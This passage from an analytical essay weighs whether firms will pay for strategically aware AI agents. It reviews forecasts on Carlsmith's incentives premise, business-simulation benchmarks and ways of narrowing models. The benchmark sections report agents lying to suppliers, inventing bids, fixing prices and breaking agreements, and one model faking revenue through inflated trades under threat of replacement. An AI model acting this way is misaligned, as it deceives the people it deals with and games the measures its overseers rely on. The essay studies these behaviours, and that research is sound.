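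Specialised products could win the market while still running on general-purpose models. A manufacturer might buy a product that only checks contracts, but the model inside could be the same one that another customer uses to plan a takeover.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a similar position in his answer to Gwern. He accepts that people will build agents and doesn't claim that a person must always supervise them, but he sees tools and agents as specialising rather than competing. He argues that the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a large model to predict a fixed body of data. This model supplies most of the capability, and a small adapter then turns it into a chatbot or an agent. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5 went into the predictive model. Developers have since devoted much more computation to reinforcement learning,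 in which a model learns by acting and receiving rewards, so the predictive model's share is now smaller. Even if Barak's original description still held, a predictor trained on most of the internet would contain a great deal of information about power, and anyone with access could add the adapter that makes it act.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, which gives firms a commercial reason to keep tight control whatever the model knows. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. This fits the manufacturer while one order in fifty goes wrong. If the rate falls to one in fifty thousand, the supervisor's salary may cost more than the errors, and the firm would then have a commercial reason to remove the supervisor. The argument also assumes that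 errors cost the buyer something, so it gives firms no commercial reason to restrain an agent that reliably makes money for its owner at a stranger's expense.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace questions whether the qualities that make AI systems sell are the ones that make them dangerous. "Goal-directed" covers many kinds of behaviour, and economic pressure may favour a much weaker kind than the one that would drive a system to seek control of the world. An employer wants an assistant who finishes the job within the office rules, and seldom wants one who would do anything to finish it.

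### What reviewers thought of the premise

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, asked outside reviewers to estimate the probability of each of his premises. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their answers and main objections. The superforecasters answered almost the same questions. All the figures for the Incentives premise assume that strategically aware planning systems with advanced abilities become feasible by 2070, and all predate the agents now on sale.

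| Forecaster | Incentives | Comment most relevant to the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | Some tasks that people want automated require an agent by definition |
| Lifland | 90% | Wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 90% | Median of a group forecast |
| Carlsmith | 80% | Modular or non-planning systems might do the work instead |
| Garfinkel | 80% | Available techniques are the main reason to accept it |
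| Aschenbrenner | 80% | Main objections concern other premises |
| Tarsney | 80% | Main objections concern other premises |
| Wallace | 80% | Main objections concern other premises |
| Levinstein | 65% | Main objections concern other premises |
| Nanda | 50% | Discussion of deployment neglects people's biases |
| Anonymous software engineer | 50% | Demand for machine learning might slow down |
| Anonymous computer scientist | 50% | Hesitant about how Carlsmith defines the systems |
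| Thorstad | 20% | Wanted clarity about agentic planning and the breadth of awareness required |

The low figures support this section's case less than they seem to. None of the main objections listed for reviewers at 65% or below is that specialised products would outsell strategically aware ones. Thorstad's comments are about what the premise means, and a reader who thinks strategic awareness requires a very broad understanding of power will naturally expect less demand for it. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad says a direct challenge to the premise would argue, on financial or political grounds, that nobody able to build such systems would have strong incentives to do so.

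Definitions affected the superforecasters too. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), one of them gave two sets of forecasts for two meanings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform where others joined in. The 90% is the median of everyone's last answer. Discussion may have improved the forecast, but it also means the answers were not independent.

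"Strong incentives" is just as vague. In a later online argument about the premise, one participant proposed a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending, while another had something much larger in mind. The second participant also suggested that strong demand for strategically aware systems might come only after other kinds of AI had automated most of the economy, when it would matter much less.

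Carlsmith also set a low bar for the premise. He expected systems without strategic awareness to play a key role in the economy either way, and his 20% covers only futures in which practically no other kind is in use. Someone could therefore agree with the superforecasters' 90% and still expect most AI products to be bounded and specialised.

### The facts in dispute

Even with agreed definitions, the two sides would predict different results when a firm loosens its controls. Suppose the manufacturer runs two purchasing agents for a year on the same general model, one that orders freely and one that proposes three options to a manager. Drexler would expect the second to capture nearly all the savings, and Gwern would expect it to fall behind as the model improved. The result depends on how much value a good deal loses while awaiting approval, how often the manager catches a serious mistake,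 and how often the manager overrules a good choice.

A different comparison would test whether the manufacturer needs the general model at all. A purchasing model limited to data on parts, prices and delivery dates might negotiate almost as well as one that could also model the supplier's finances and fears. If it did, the choice would depend on whether a developer could build and maintain it for less than the cost of adapting a general model that thousands of other customers also pay for. Kokotajlo expects general models to win, as cars did over conveyor belts, because cars from one factory can serve nearly every route, even though a conveyor belt may suit any one route better.

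The answers may also change once competitors respond. Drexler's executives keep their authority because giving it up brings little benefit and growing risk. If a rival handed its strategy to an AI and began to take their customers, the executives would have to work out whether the rival's success came from the AI's judgement, its freedom to act on that judgement, or costs borne by others.

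## Whether agents that anticipate others earn more

Researchers have begun to put language models in charge of small simulated businesses and measure their profits. These experiments give some idea of what a buyer might gain from a model that anticipates suppliers and rivals, but an agent may earn more for other reasons, such as managing its stock better or deceiving others.

### A business with nobody to outwit

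*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a single agent in a business where nobody bargains or competes. The agent runs 20 simulated vending machines in factories, campuses, housing blocks, shops and offices for 180 days. It starts with 40,000 yuan and can choose from 1,372 products. All stock passes through one warehouse, orders take about three days to arrive, each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, and unsold goods expire. The simulated customers behave roughly like those in a real vending company's sales records, but the agent has to infer what they want from what they buy.

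The models competed against a controller that follows textbook rules for managing stock. For each product, the controller compares the profit from one more sale with the loss from one more leftover. If a bottle earns three yuan when it sells and loses one when it doesn't, the controller stocks enough to meet demand about three times out of four. It estimates demand from the previous 30 days, restocks weekly and tests small price changes. It has no model of anything beyond the vending business.

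| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Growth per dollar of computing (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 1,117 |
| Rule-based controller | 211 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 1,920 |

The figures for the models are averages of three runs. A fixed set of rules beat four of the five models, though each ran at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rules in every run, by an average of nearly 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000 at seven yuan to the dollar.

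The ranking per dollar of computing is very different, with DeepSeek's model first and GPT-6.1 Sol last. But the figures imply that GPT-6.1 Sol used only about $240 of computing per run, against about $3 for DeepSeek's model. A firm with 20 machines can't multiply its profit by running the cheaper model eighty times, so it would do better to pay the $240. The ranking would matter more to a firm with a single machine, because the extra profit from using GPT-6.1 Sol might not cover the extra cost.

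GPT-6.1 Sol won even though its prices, given what it had in stock, were further from the most profitable ones than any other operator's. It kept its machines 89% full, compared with 65% for the controller, and in this simulation fuller machines attract more customers. Some of its lead may therefore come from keeping machines full, which a programmer could add to the controller's rules. The weaker models often failed at simple stock-keeping. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that hadn't sold for weeks, when it already had 2,158 unexpired units in the warehouse.

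AutoVend tests open-ended planning. No supplier haggles and no competitor reacts, so even GPT-6.1 Sol's result isn't evidence that strategic awareness increases earnings.

### Haggling over coffee

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which language models run two farms, two coffee roasters and two retailers, each trying to maximise its own income. The model under test runs one roaster for 90 simulated days, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. The firms can send each other any message, but only an offer that a seller has accepted is binding.

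Sonnet 5.5 also did best as the tested roaster, with an average net income of $15,925, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at $14,369. A rule-based roaster made $3,163, and three of the eight models did worse than that. Sonnet 5.5 earned about five times as much as the rule-based roaster, although in AutoVend it had finished with only about half as much as the rule-based agent. It may be stronger at dealing with other firms, but the two simulations use different software and different rules, and in CoffeeBench Sonnet was negotiating with copies of itself.

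The bargaining records are more direct evidence. Sonnet's offers for unroasted coffee averaged 15% below the farmer's asking price, against 2% to 9% for the other models. The farmers rejected more of its offers, but their asking prices then fell further than in any other model's runs. Sonnet paid about $4 a kilogram, while the others paid $5 to $7. The goods Sonnet sold had cost it about $17,000. At $6 a kilogram, they would have cost at most about $8,500 more, a little over half its net income. The manufacturer hopes for this kind of gain from a bracket-buying agent that can tell how badly a supplier needs the order. As Sugiura and colleagues point out, most of the gain came at the farmers' expense, but a roaster would still pay for it.

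Selling more coffee could largely make up for weaker bargaining. GPT-6 Astra paid more for its beans but earned nearly as much, because it sold about $10,000 more coffee. It issued over half its business commands through a trading script it had written, which accepted offers above a minimum price and paid bills when they fell due. At its lowest reasoning setting, Sonnet still had a gross margin of 48%, down from 52%, but it sold less than half as much and earned far less. The final profits alone don't show how much of Sonnet's success came from understanding farmers and how much from keeping the roaster in use.

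Sugiura and colleagues observed no misconduct in these runs, and none of the tested models sent a message to the rival roaster. The absence of messages is good evidence against collusion between the roasters, but it might not reveal a false claim to a farmer about a better offer elsewhere.

They then told both roasters that the board would replace them unless they reached $20,000 of revenue in 30 days, more than any model had managed without a target. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so that each could record $30,000 of revenue. The trade went ahead in all three runs when a second copy of Astra or Kimi K3.1 Pro ran the rival, and in two when Gemini 3.8 Flash did, but Sonnet 5.5 always refused.

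These schemes required some understanding of what the other firm wanted, but they did not benefit the owner. When the board set a target for net income, two copies of Astra sold each other a single kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000. One of them later turned away orders from both retailers to protect its net income figure, because roasting would have used up the overpriced kilogram first. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, stopped the inflated trades. The agents then pursued the target by legitimate means, such as selling below cost, which an owner might not want either.

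### Good bargainers and high earners

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured bargaining separately from profit. It gave 18 models 100,000 yuan each and a simulated year to run up to four online shops, buying from 576 suppliers, about a quarter of them fraudulent. Fixed rules determine what each supplier will accept, and a language model only puts the decisions into words, so an agent can't talk a supplier into breaking its rules.

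The best bargainer was Claude Opus 4.7. On average, it covered 81% of the distance between a product's public reference price and the lowest price the supplier would take, while accepting the first quote would have covered 50%. It also sent almost no money to fraudulent suppliers. Yet it finished eighth, with about 259,000 yuan. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with 1.43 million, though more than 18% of its spending on orders went to fraudulent suppliers. Fan and colleagues explain that the frauds were survivable because some suppliers charged inflated prices still within the range of honest prices, and others delivered most of the goods.

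These two models are exceptions. Across all 18 models, those that read suppliers well tended to end up richer. Based on the averages that Fan and colleagues report, the correlation between the models' rankings by bargaining and by final assets is about 0.7, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. General ability may explain much of this, since a model that bargains well is probably also better at choosing products. Only 6% of the models' actions were conversations with suppliers, and most of the rest were chores such as shipping orders and withdrawing money.

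### Vending machines in competition

The best-known tests of this kind come from Andon Labs, a company that tries out AI agents at running businesses. In its Vending-Bench 2, as Epoch AI describes it, a model runs one simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. The model has to negotiate with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and handle late deliveries and refund requests. In the Arena version, usually four agents run machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. They can see each other's prices and stock, send emails, and trade goods or money.

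Some very profitable models behaved badly. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017.59, compared with the previous record of $5,478.16. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it lied to one supplier to get a 40% discount, and TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* adds that it avoided refunds and coordinated prices with competitors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a new record of $11,182 later in the year while inventing bids from other suppliers. In at least some of these tests, the prompt told the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, so the models may have misbehaved partly because they were following instructions.

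Opus 5 also showed something close to strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the model started wholesaling without being told to, and offered competing operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Devising this offer requires recognizing that control over a rival's supplies can give control over the rival's prices. In the same tests, Andon Labs counted eleven broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3.

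One of the broken agreements shows how hard it is to separate foresight from misconduct. In TechCrunch's account, relayed by Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin and could expect most of the sales, because customers in the Arena nearly always choose the cheapest option. An honest agent with the same foresight could also have undercut its rivals by a cent, but without the false promise, those rivals might have been charging much less than $2.15.

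Other results count against the idea that agents earn more through misconduct. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, which draws on an interview with Andon Labs, calls GPT-5.5 "basically clean" and says that it won its Arena round just by offering lower prices. Setting lower prices also involves anticipating others, since it depends on guessing how customers will respond to a cheaper machine next to a competitor's, but it doesn't require a broad theory of power.

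Claude Fable 5 behaved much worse and earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the model lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock. In five Arena runs against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, it was the only model that proposed fixing prices, and it finished behind both. GPT-5.5 never accepted such a proposal. If two sellers keep their prices up and a third doesn't, the third gets the customers, which may be partly why Fable 5 lost. It also earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting when it ran a machine alone.

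### What Opus 4.8 got wrong

Opus 4.8's results could be read as evidence that honesty reduces an agent's earnings. Andon Labs subtitled its post on the model "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". Earlier Claude models had deceived suppliers and used their leverage over competitors. Andon Labs found no case of Opus 4.8 doing either, though it still joined price-fixing schemes, less often than the earlier models had. Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models on Vending-Bench 2, and lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

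Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists mistakes that mostly have nothing to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena it priced a Coke well above its competitors' and kept the price there after sales had stopped, on the theory that it was a premium brand. Two of these errors, trusting the fraudsters and misjudging the customers, are failures to anticipate other people, which suggests that anticipation is worth money.

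Opus 4.7 got honest suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, but this result is harder to interpret. Part of the difference may come from better judgement about how low suppliers would go, and part from inventing competing offers, which Andon Labs had seen earlier models do.

Memory probably also explains some of the losses. When Andon Labs lowered the reasoning setting one step from its maximum, Opus 4.8 did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At the maximum, it produced about five times as much reasoning text, which filled its working memory and forced it to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it lost information it needed. A buyer who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model was too honest for business, even though a cheaper setting would have recovered much of the money.

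The rankings also change from one simulation to the next. Opus 4.7 scores higher than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on Vending-Bench 2, but well below both on E-Commerce Bench. Each average comes from a handful of runs. None of the scores on Vending-Bench 2 comes near the $63,000 a year that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn there, so the models are missing most of the available profit. The scores don't separate profit lost to weak bargaining from profit lost to running out of stock.

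### Lies and mistakes in 2,583 emails

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied the agents' behaviour in the Arena more systematically in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, using all 2,583 emails that agents sent each other in 20 year-long runs with 13 models. One language model classified each email, a program checked the email's factual claims against the simulator's records, and another language model looked for intent in a summary of the sender's reasoning. The researchers counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices or divide up customers.

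By this standard, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and every run had at least one. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false factual claims, and about 21% involved collusion.

Many of the false claims may have been honest mistakes. Li and colleagues had reasoning summaries for 218 of the misaligned emails, and these confirmed bad intent in only 33, and in none of the 131 that made false factual claims. A summary can leave out a motive, so the true counts may be higher. But 137 of the false claims were about payments, which the agents could have checked in their bank records, and in 73% of those cases the agent had looked at the records within the previous day. An agent that tells a competitor it has paid when it hasn't may have lost track, and the claim is strategic only if the agent was cheating.

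Carelessness can't explain everything, because agents were more likely to keep promises they made in misaligned emails. They carried out 57% of the transfers of goods or money promised in those emails, compared with 32% of those promised in neutral ones. When an agent offered a payment with a doubtful proposal, it often intended to pay.

Li and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a model performs and how often it sends misaligned emails (rank correlation −0.07). They measured performance by what each model earned when it ran a machine alone, with no rival to collude with. The result suggests that better business operators are no more prone to misconduct than worse ones, though a sample of only 12 models could easily miss a moderate relation. It doesn't show whether misconduct raises profits. Testing that would require comparing the same model's Arena profits when it could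 deceive and collude with its profits when it couldn't.

The same 12 models earned an average of $1,447 in the Arena and $3,076 alone. Nine of them earned less against competitors, and the largest falls were among the most capable models. Some loss is inevitable when four machines share one set of customers. A vendor who advertised the solo profits would be promising buyers about twice what these models earned in competition.

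Narrower experiments that Li and colleagues cite give more support to the idea that strategic skill improves results. Bianchi and colleagues (2024) found that when language models negotiated with each other, stronger models did better and manipulative tactics improved results. El and Zou (2025) found that training models to succeed in competition improved their performance but also made them more deceptive. In both cases, part of the measured gain may come from conduct that a cautious company would forbid.

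Results for pricing are similar. Fish and colleagues (2024) found that language models that could see each other's prices came to collude without any agreement. Keppo and colleagues (2026) found that such collusion weakens when the agents differ from one another as much as those of real companies would. The profit from a pricing agent may therefore depend on which agents competitors have bought, and a trial in which every firm uses the same model could overstate it.

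### An advantage that customers didn't notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded real people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received a budget of $100. Their agents then negotiated on the company's Slack for a week without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In the copy whose deals were honored, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other copies, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and less capable model.

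In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. After accounting for differences between items, Anthropic estimated that an Opus agent sold the same thing for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one case Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same person for $65. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference. The advantage seems to have come from the model's ability, which a customer can't get by telling a weaker model to bargain harder.

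Customers hardly noticed the difference between the two models. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06. Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result, a split that could easily be chance. When asked whether they would pay for an agent like this, 46% said yes, but the question didn't cover how much more they would pay for the better one.

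Customers pay for the improvement they expect, and these customers had little reason to expect one. At the real market's rate of about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases per person, Opus's better prices would have been worth around $14 to each customer. If a vendor charged $10 extra for Opus, the customer would come out about $4 ahead but would see only the extra charge, and might well choose Haiku. A dishonest vendor could also charge for Opus, supply Haiku and lose few customers. Publishing a trial like Anthropic's would help, although buyers might prefer evidence from another source because Anthropic sells both models.

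A company can more easily notice a difference. The manufacturer could divide its bracket suppliers at random between two agents and compare the invoices after six months. If it spends $5 million a year on parts, a 2% saving is worth $100,000, which its accountants would find. A company that carries out one merger in ten years can't run this comparison. It will never know what a different negotiator would have got, so it has to rely on reputation or the vendor's word.

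The benefit of strategic awareness is easiest to measure in routine, repeated purchases, but those purchases also provide data that a developer could use to train a specialised bargaining program instead. A broad understanding of power is probably most useful in rare, complicated deals, where a buyer is least likely to find out whether it helped. Both points weaken the claim that buyers will pay for strategic awareness.

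Project Deal can't show how much strategic awareness contributed. Opus is better than Haiku at many things, including following a long conversation and describing a bike attractively, and any of these skills could raise a price. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company trading with their colleagues, and nobody's job depended on the result, so a professional buyer might have noticed more.

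### The same model with and without strategic knowledge

None of these experiments varies only what a model knows about other people's incentives. Successive Claude models differ in their whole training, and a rule-based controller differs from a language model in almost every respect. CoffeeBench comes closest, because Sugiura and colleagues ran the same models at high and low reasoning settings. Six of the eight earned less at the low setting, but they also stopped writing scripts to help run the business, so less reasoning affected much more than their understanding of the farmers.

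A better experiment would give two versions of one model the same paid work. A company with thousands of suppliers, such as Walmart, could randomly assign each supplier to negotiate with one of the two versions. Both versions would know about parts, prices and delivery dates, but only one could reason about a supplier's finances, its other customers and what the supplier would infer from an offer. The company would forbid both versions to lie and check their messages, since otherwise the version that could reason about suppliers might get lower prices by inventing competing bids. The trial would need to last long enough to show whether suppliers that had accepted very low prices began to deliver late or stopped selling to the company.

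Making the less knowledgeable version would be the difficult part. If the company only hid the supplier's accounts, it would measure only the value of that information, because a general model would still know what a cash shortage is and could guess that the supplier had one. An instruction to ignore leverage might not work, and the company would have trouble checking whether it had. Training the knowledge out could damage other skills the job needs, and the model would then do worse because of that damage rather than the missing knowledge.

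The company could also add to the trial a specialised program that models only each supplier's costs and patience. If this program saved as much as the full model, the trial would show that anticipating others saves money but that the broad awareness Carlsmith describes adds nothing on this task. The low price Sonnet got for coffee is consistent with that outcome, because an agent negotiating for beans has to estimate how long a farmer can afford to wait but doesn't have to know what it could do with more computing power.

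## What it costs to build a narrow model

A developer that sells a purchasing model with no understanding of power has to recover the cost of building it from the firms that want one. A narrow model needs its own data, tests and updates when the work changes, and only one kind of customer pays for them. The maker of a general model can recover its costs more easily because one training run serves customers who buy brackets, write software and plan mergers.

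The narrow model can still be the cheaper product if it costs less to run. Let *F* be the yearly cost of its data, testing and upkeep, *g* the yearly cost of doing one customer's work with a general model, and *s* the cost of doing it with the narrow one. The narrow model breaks even at

*F* / (*g* − *s*)

customers. Suppose *F* is $540,000, *g* is $3,000 and *s* is $300. The developer then needs 200 customers. If the price of the general model halves, it needs 450.

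Some general models are already far cheaper than that. In the AutoVend experiment, the cheapest one ran 20 vending machines for half a year on about $3 of computing, or about $6 a year. A narrow model competing with that price would need 90,000 customers to recover the cost of building it, even if it cost nothing to run.

Small differences in quality can also outweigh the savings in running costs. If the manufacturer spends $5 million a year on parts and using the narrow model raises that by 0.1%, the manufacturer loses $5,000 to save $2,700 on computing.

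### Small models for single jobs

The tenfold saving in this example is the low end of an estimate in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Belcak and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia. They estimate that serving a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Their main argument is that agents mostly use language models for repetitive subtasks, such as putting a supplier's quote into a fixed format, and that a small model can learn each one.

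In the method Belcak and colleagues propose, a firm starts with a working agent built on a general model. The firm records the agent's requests, removes confidential details and groups similar requests. It then fine-tunes, or further trains, a small model on each group. This takes roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples and often only a few hours on a few processors. Belcak and colleagues concede that a specialized model's servers may sit idle while a general model's stay busy, and that somebody has to maintain them. They think "the jury is still out" on whether these costs cancel the saving.

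A small model isn't necessarily narrow. The recommended small models first learn from broad text, in a stage called pretraining, and fine-tuning then adds a skill without reliably removing what the model already learned. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which covers models small enough to run on a user's device, notes that planning, tool use and recovery from errors depend on reasoning, coding and problem-solving learned in pretraining.

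Designers of mixed systems also tend to keep a large model for difficult decisions. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends small models as the default and large ones for complex reasoning and safety-critical judgement. The manufacturer would use a small model to read the quotes and a large one to decide what to do when a supplier threatens to walk away. This could save a lot of money, but strategic awareness would remain in the part of the system where it has the most influence.

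Specialising a cheap model doesn't always make it competitive. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) describes a science model made by training the general model GLM-5.3-Flash on research tasks written by physicists. The science model scored about 7 on the FrontierPhysics test, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 33. This isn't a fair test of specialisation, because the science model started from a much weaker model, but a laboratory choosing between the two would still see the gap.

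### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Filtering training data gives a developer more control over what a model knows. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A program first flagged documents containing at least two words from a blocklist. In one version, a small classifier then screened some of the flagged documents to determine which to keep. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection.

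O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data using less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models scored at chance on the harder form of a biology test but showed no loss in general knowledge or common sense. They also resisted relearning the removed material through 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training on relevant text. Preparing the data can cost more than running the filter. The biology test and its companion datasets reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

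In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made the method more precise by removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model lost a little ability in biology and had no detectable loss in other subjects, though more aggressive filters made models worse at everything.

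They also suggest a way to share the cost between a narrow product and a general one. Most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could train a filtered model and then teach a copy of it the missing material. The two products would share most of a training run, which could greatly reduce *F*.

Removed knowledge is easy to add back, which is a problem for a seller who promises that it will stay out. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical text after training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. Combining filtering with training against predicting such text raised this to about 2 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues got much more durable results, but they tested whether a model could answer expert questions, which is harder than predicting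 the next word of a paper.

Filtering training data may hurt a model's performance more as developers run short of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) argues from scaled-down experiments that, given enough computing, models may do better if developers stop filtering out low-quality text. Removing a topic differs from removing low-quality text, but both leave the model less to learn from.

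### Cutting down a finished model

A developer can avoid training a new model by removing knowledge from an existing one, which researchers call unlearning. One leading method trains the existing model further until its internal response to unwanted text becomes random, while its response to other text stays the same. Rathi and Radford found that a model treated this way needed only one-thirteenth as much text to recover its medical knowledge as their most thoroughly filtered model did.

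O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method called circuit breaking. It worked about as well as filtering until they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which quickly restored the biology knowledge. A manufacturer that fine-tuned a model on its own invoices might therefore restore what the seller had removed, without meaning to or noticing.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, compared two ways of making a narrow model from a general one. Pruning deletes the parts that contribute least to the wanted task and retrains what remains. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to copy the large one's outputs. Pruning did better. It could shrink a 2,400-neuron network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy to fewer than 25 neurons and keep 97% accuracy on the even digits. Pruning a small language model to predict Python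 code also took less data than distilling one or training one from scratch.

Michaud and colleagues didn't test what else the pruned language models could do, so their results don't establish that the smaller models were also narrower. Once retrained, models with parts deleted at random did about as well as models that had lost the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that a model's coding skills and its other knowledge aren't stored in separate places.

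Training only on the narrow task can fail completely. In another experiment, networks had to decide whether 16 particular digits in a string of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. None of the 40 networks trained only on this task learned it. When the training data also included versions that used only four of those digits, 27 of 40 learned the full task.

The experiment may help explain why general models are so good at specific jobs, but Michaud and colleagues call its puzzle contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. The extra examples that helped were also just simpler pieces of the same problem. A model that buys brackets might need broad practice in arithmetic and reading without needing to learn the history of monopolies.

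### Why power is harder to remove than biology

The filtering and unlearning experiments removed subjects with distinctive vocabularies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. It has worked less well for broad tendencies, such as writing toxic text. Understanding power involves some facts but mostly general ideas, such as that money buys help, that a sole supplier can dictate terms, and that people can switch machines off. These ideas appear in novels, news reports, contracts and children's stories. A filter that caught them all would also remove much of the text a purchasing model needs to learn how to read a supplier's email.

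It may be possible to remove a model's understanding of power. *Position* (2026), a paper about how censors could misuse alignment techniques, says that filters based on trained models can remove abstract concepts and viewpoints, though this takes more skill than blocking facts by keyword. But none of these experiments tried to remove an understanding of power, so the resulting loss may be much larger than the losses they measured.

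A model can also infer what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A purchasing agent regularly receives such passages. If a supplier writes that it has lost its largest customer, an agent that reasons well can conclude that the supplier needs the order. *The Reasoning Trap* argues that better logical reasoning leads to situational awareness. If that is right, keeping a model narrow might require the seller to weaken the reasoning that customers pay for.

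A more limited proposal is to filter out text about how developers test and monitor AI. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to this material but haven't tested this. Even if the filtering worked, a model might learn about its situation from something other than text. Researchers at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, found that language models could detect when someone had disturbed their internal activity, and often identify the sentence where it happened. Some developers use similar disturbances during training, so a model could conceivably recognise training this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research on whether situational awareness can be prevented is still in its early stages.

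### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who founded LawZero, would keep an AI's knowledge but remove its goals. He and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and published a formal safety argument for it in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as working in three stages.

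The first stage rewrites the training data to separate claims from facts. "Steel prices will double" becomes "a supplier wrote that steel prices will double", which is true whatever happens to steel prices. In the second stage, a predictor learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, given the data. This includes the supplier's claim itself, so the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. In the third stage, ordinary software decides what to do with the prediction, and withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm.

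The central rule is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. A predictor that gained from higher steel prices could learn to give forecasts that raised them. Without such a reward, Bengio and colleagues argue, training has no reason to favour a predictor that manipulates people. They prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, mainly that serious harm would require many coordinated false answers. The theorem doesn't supply values for *R* and *C*, and it doesn't cover misuse,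 honest mistakes or agents that other people build around the predictor. The paper specifies what the first stage must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method.

Scientist AI wouldn't be a narrow model, because its predictor has to understand planning and deception to forecast what people will do. The manufacturer could ask the predictor how a supplier would respond to each of twenty offers, then have a simple program send the most profitable one. Together, the predictor and the program would plan using the predictor's understanding of the supplier, much as Carlsmith's automated chief executive plans using its earnings predictor.

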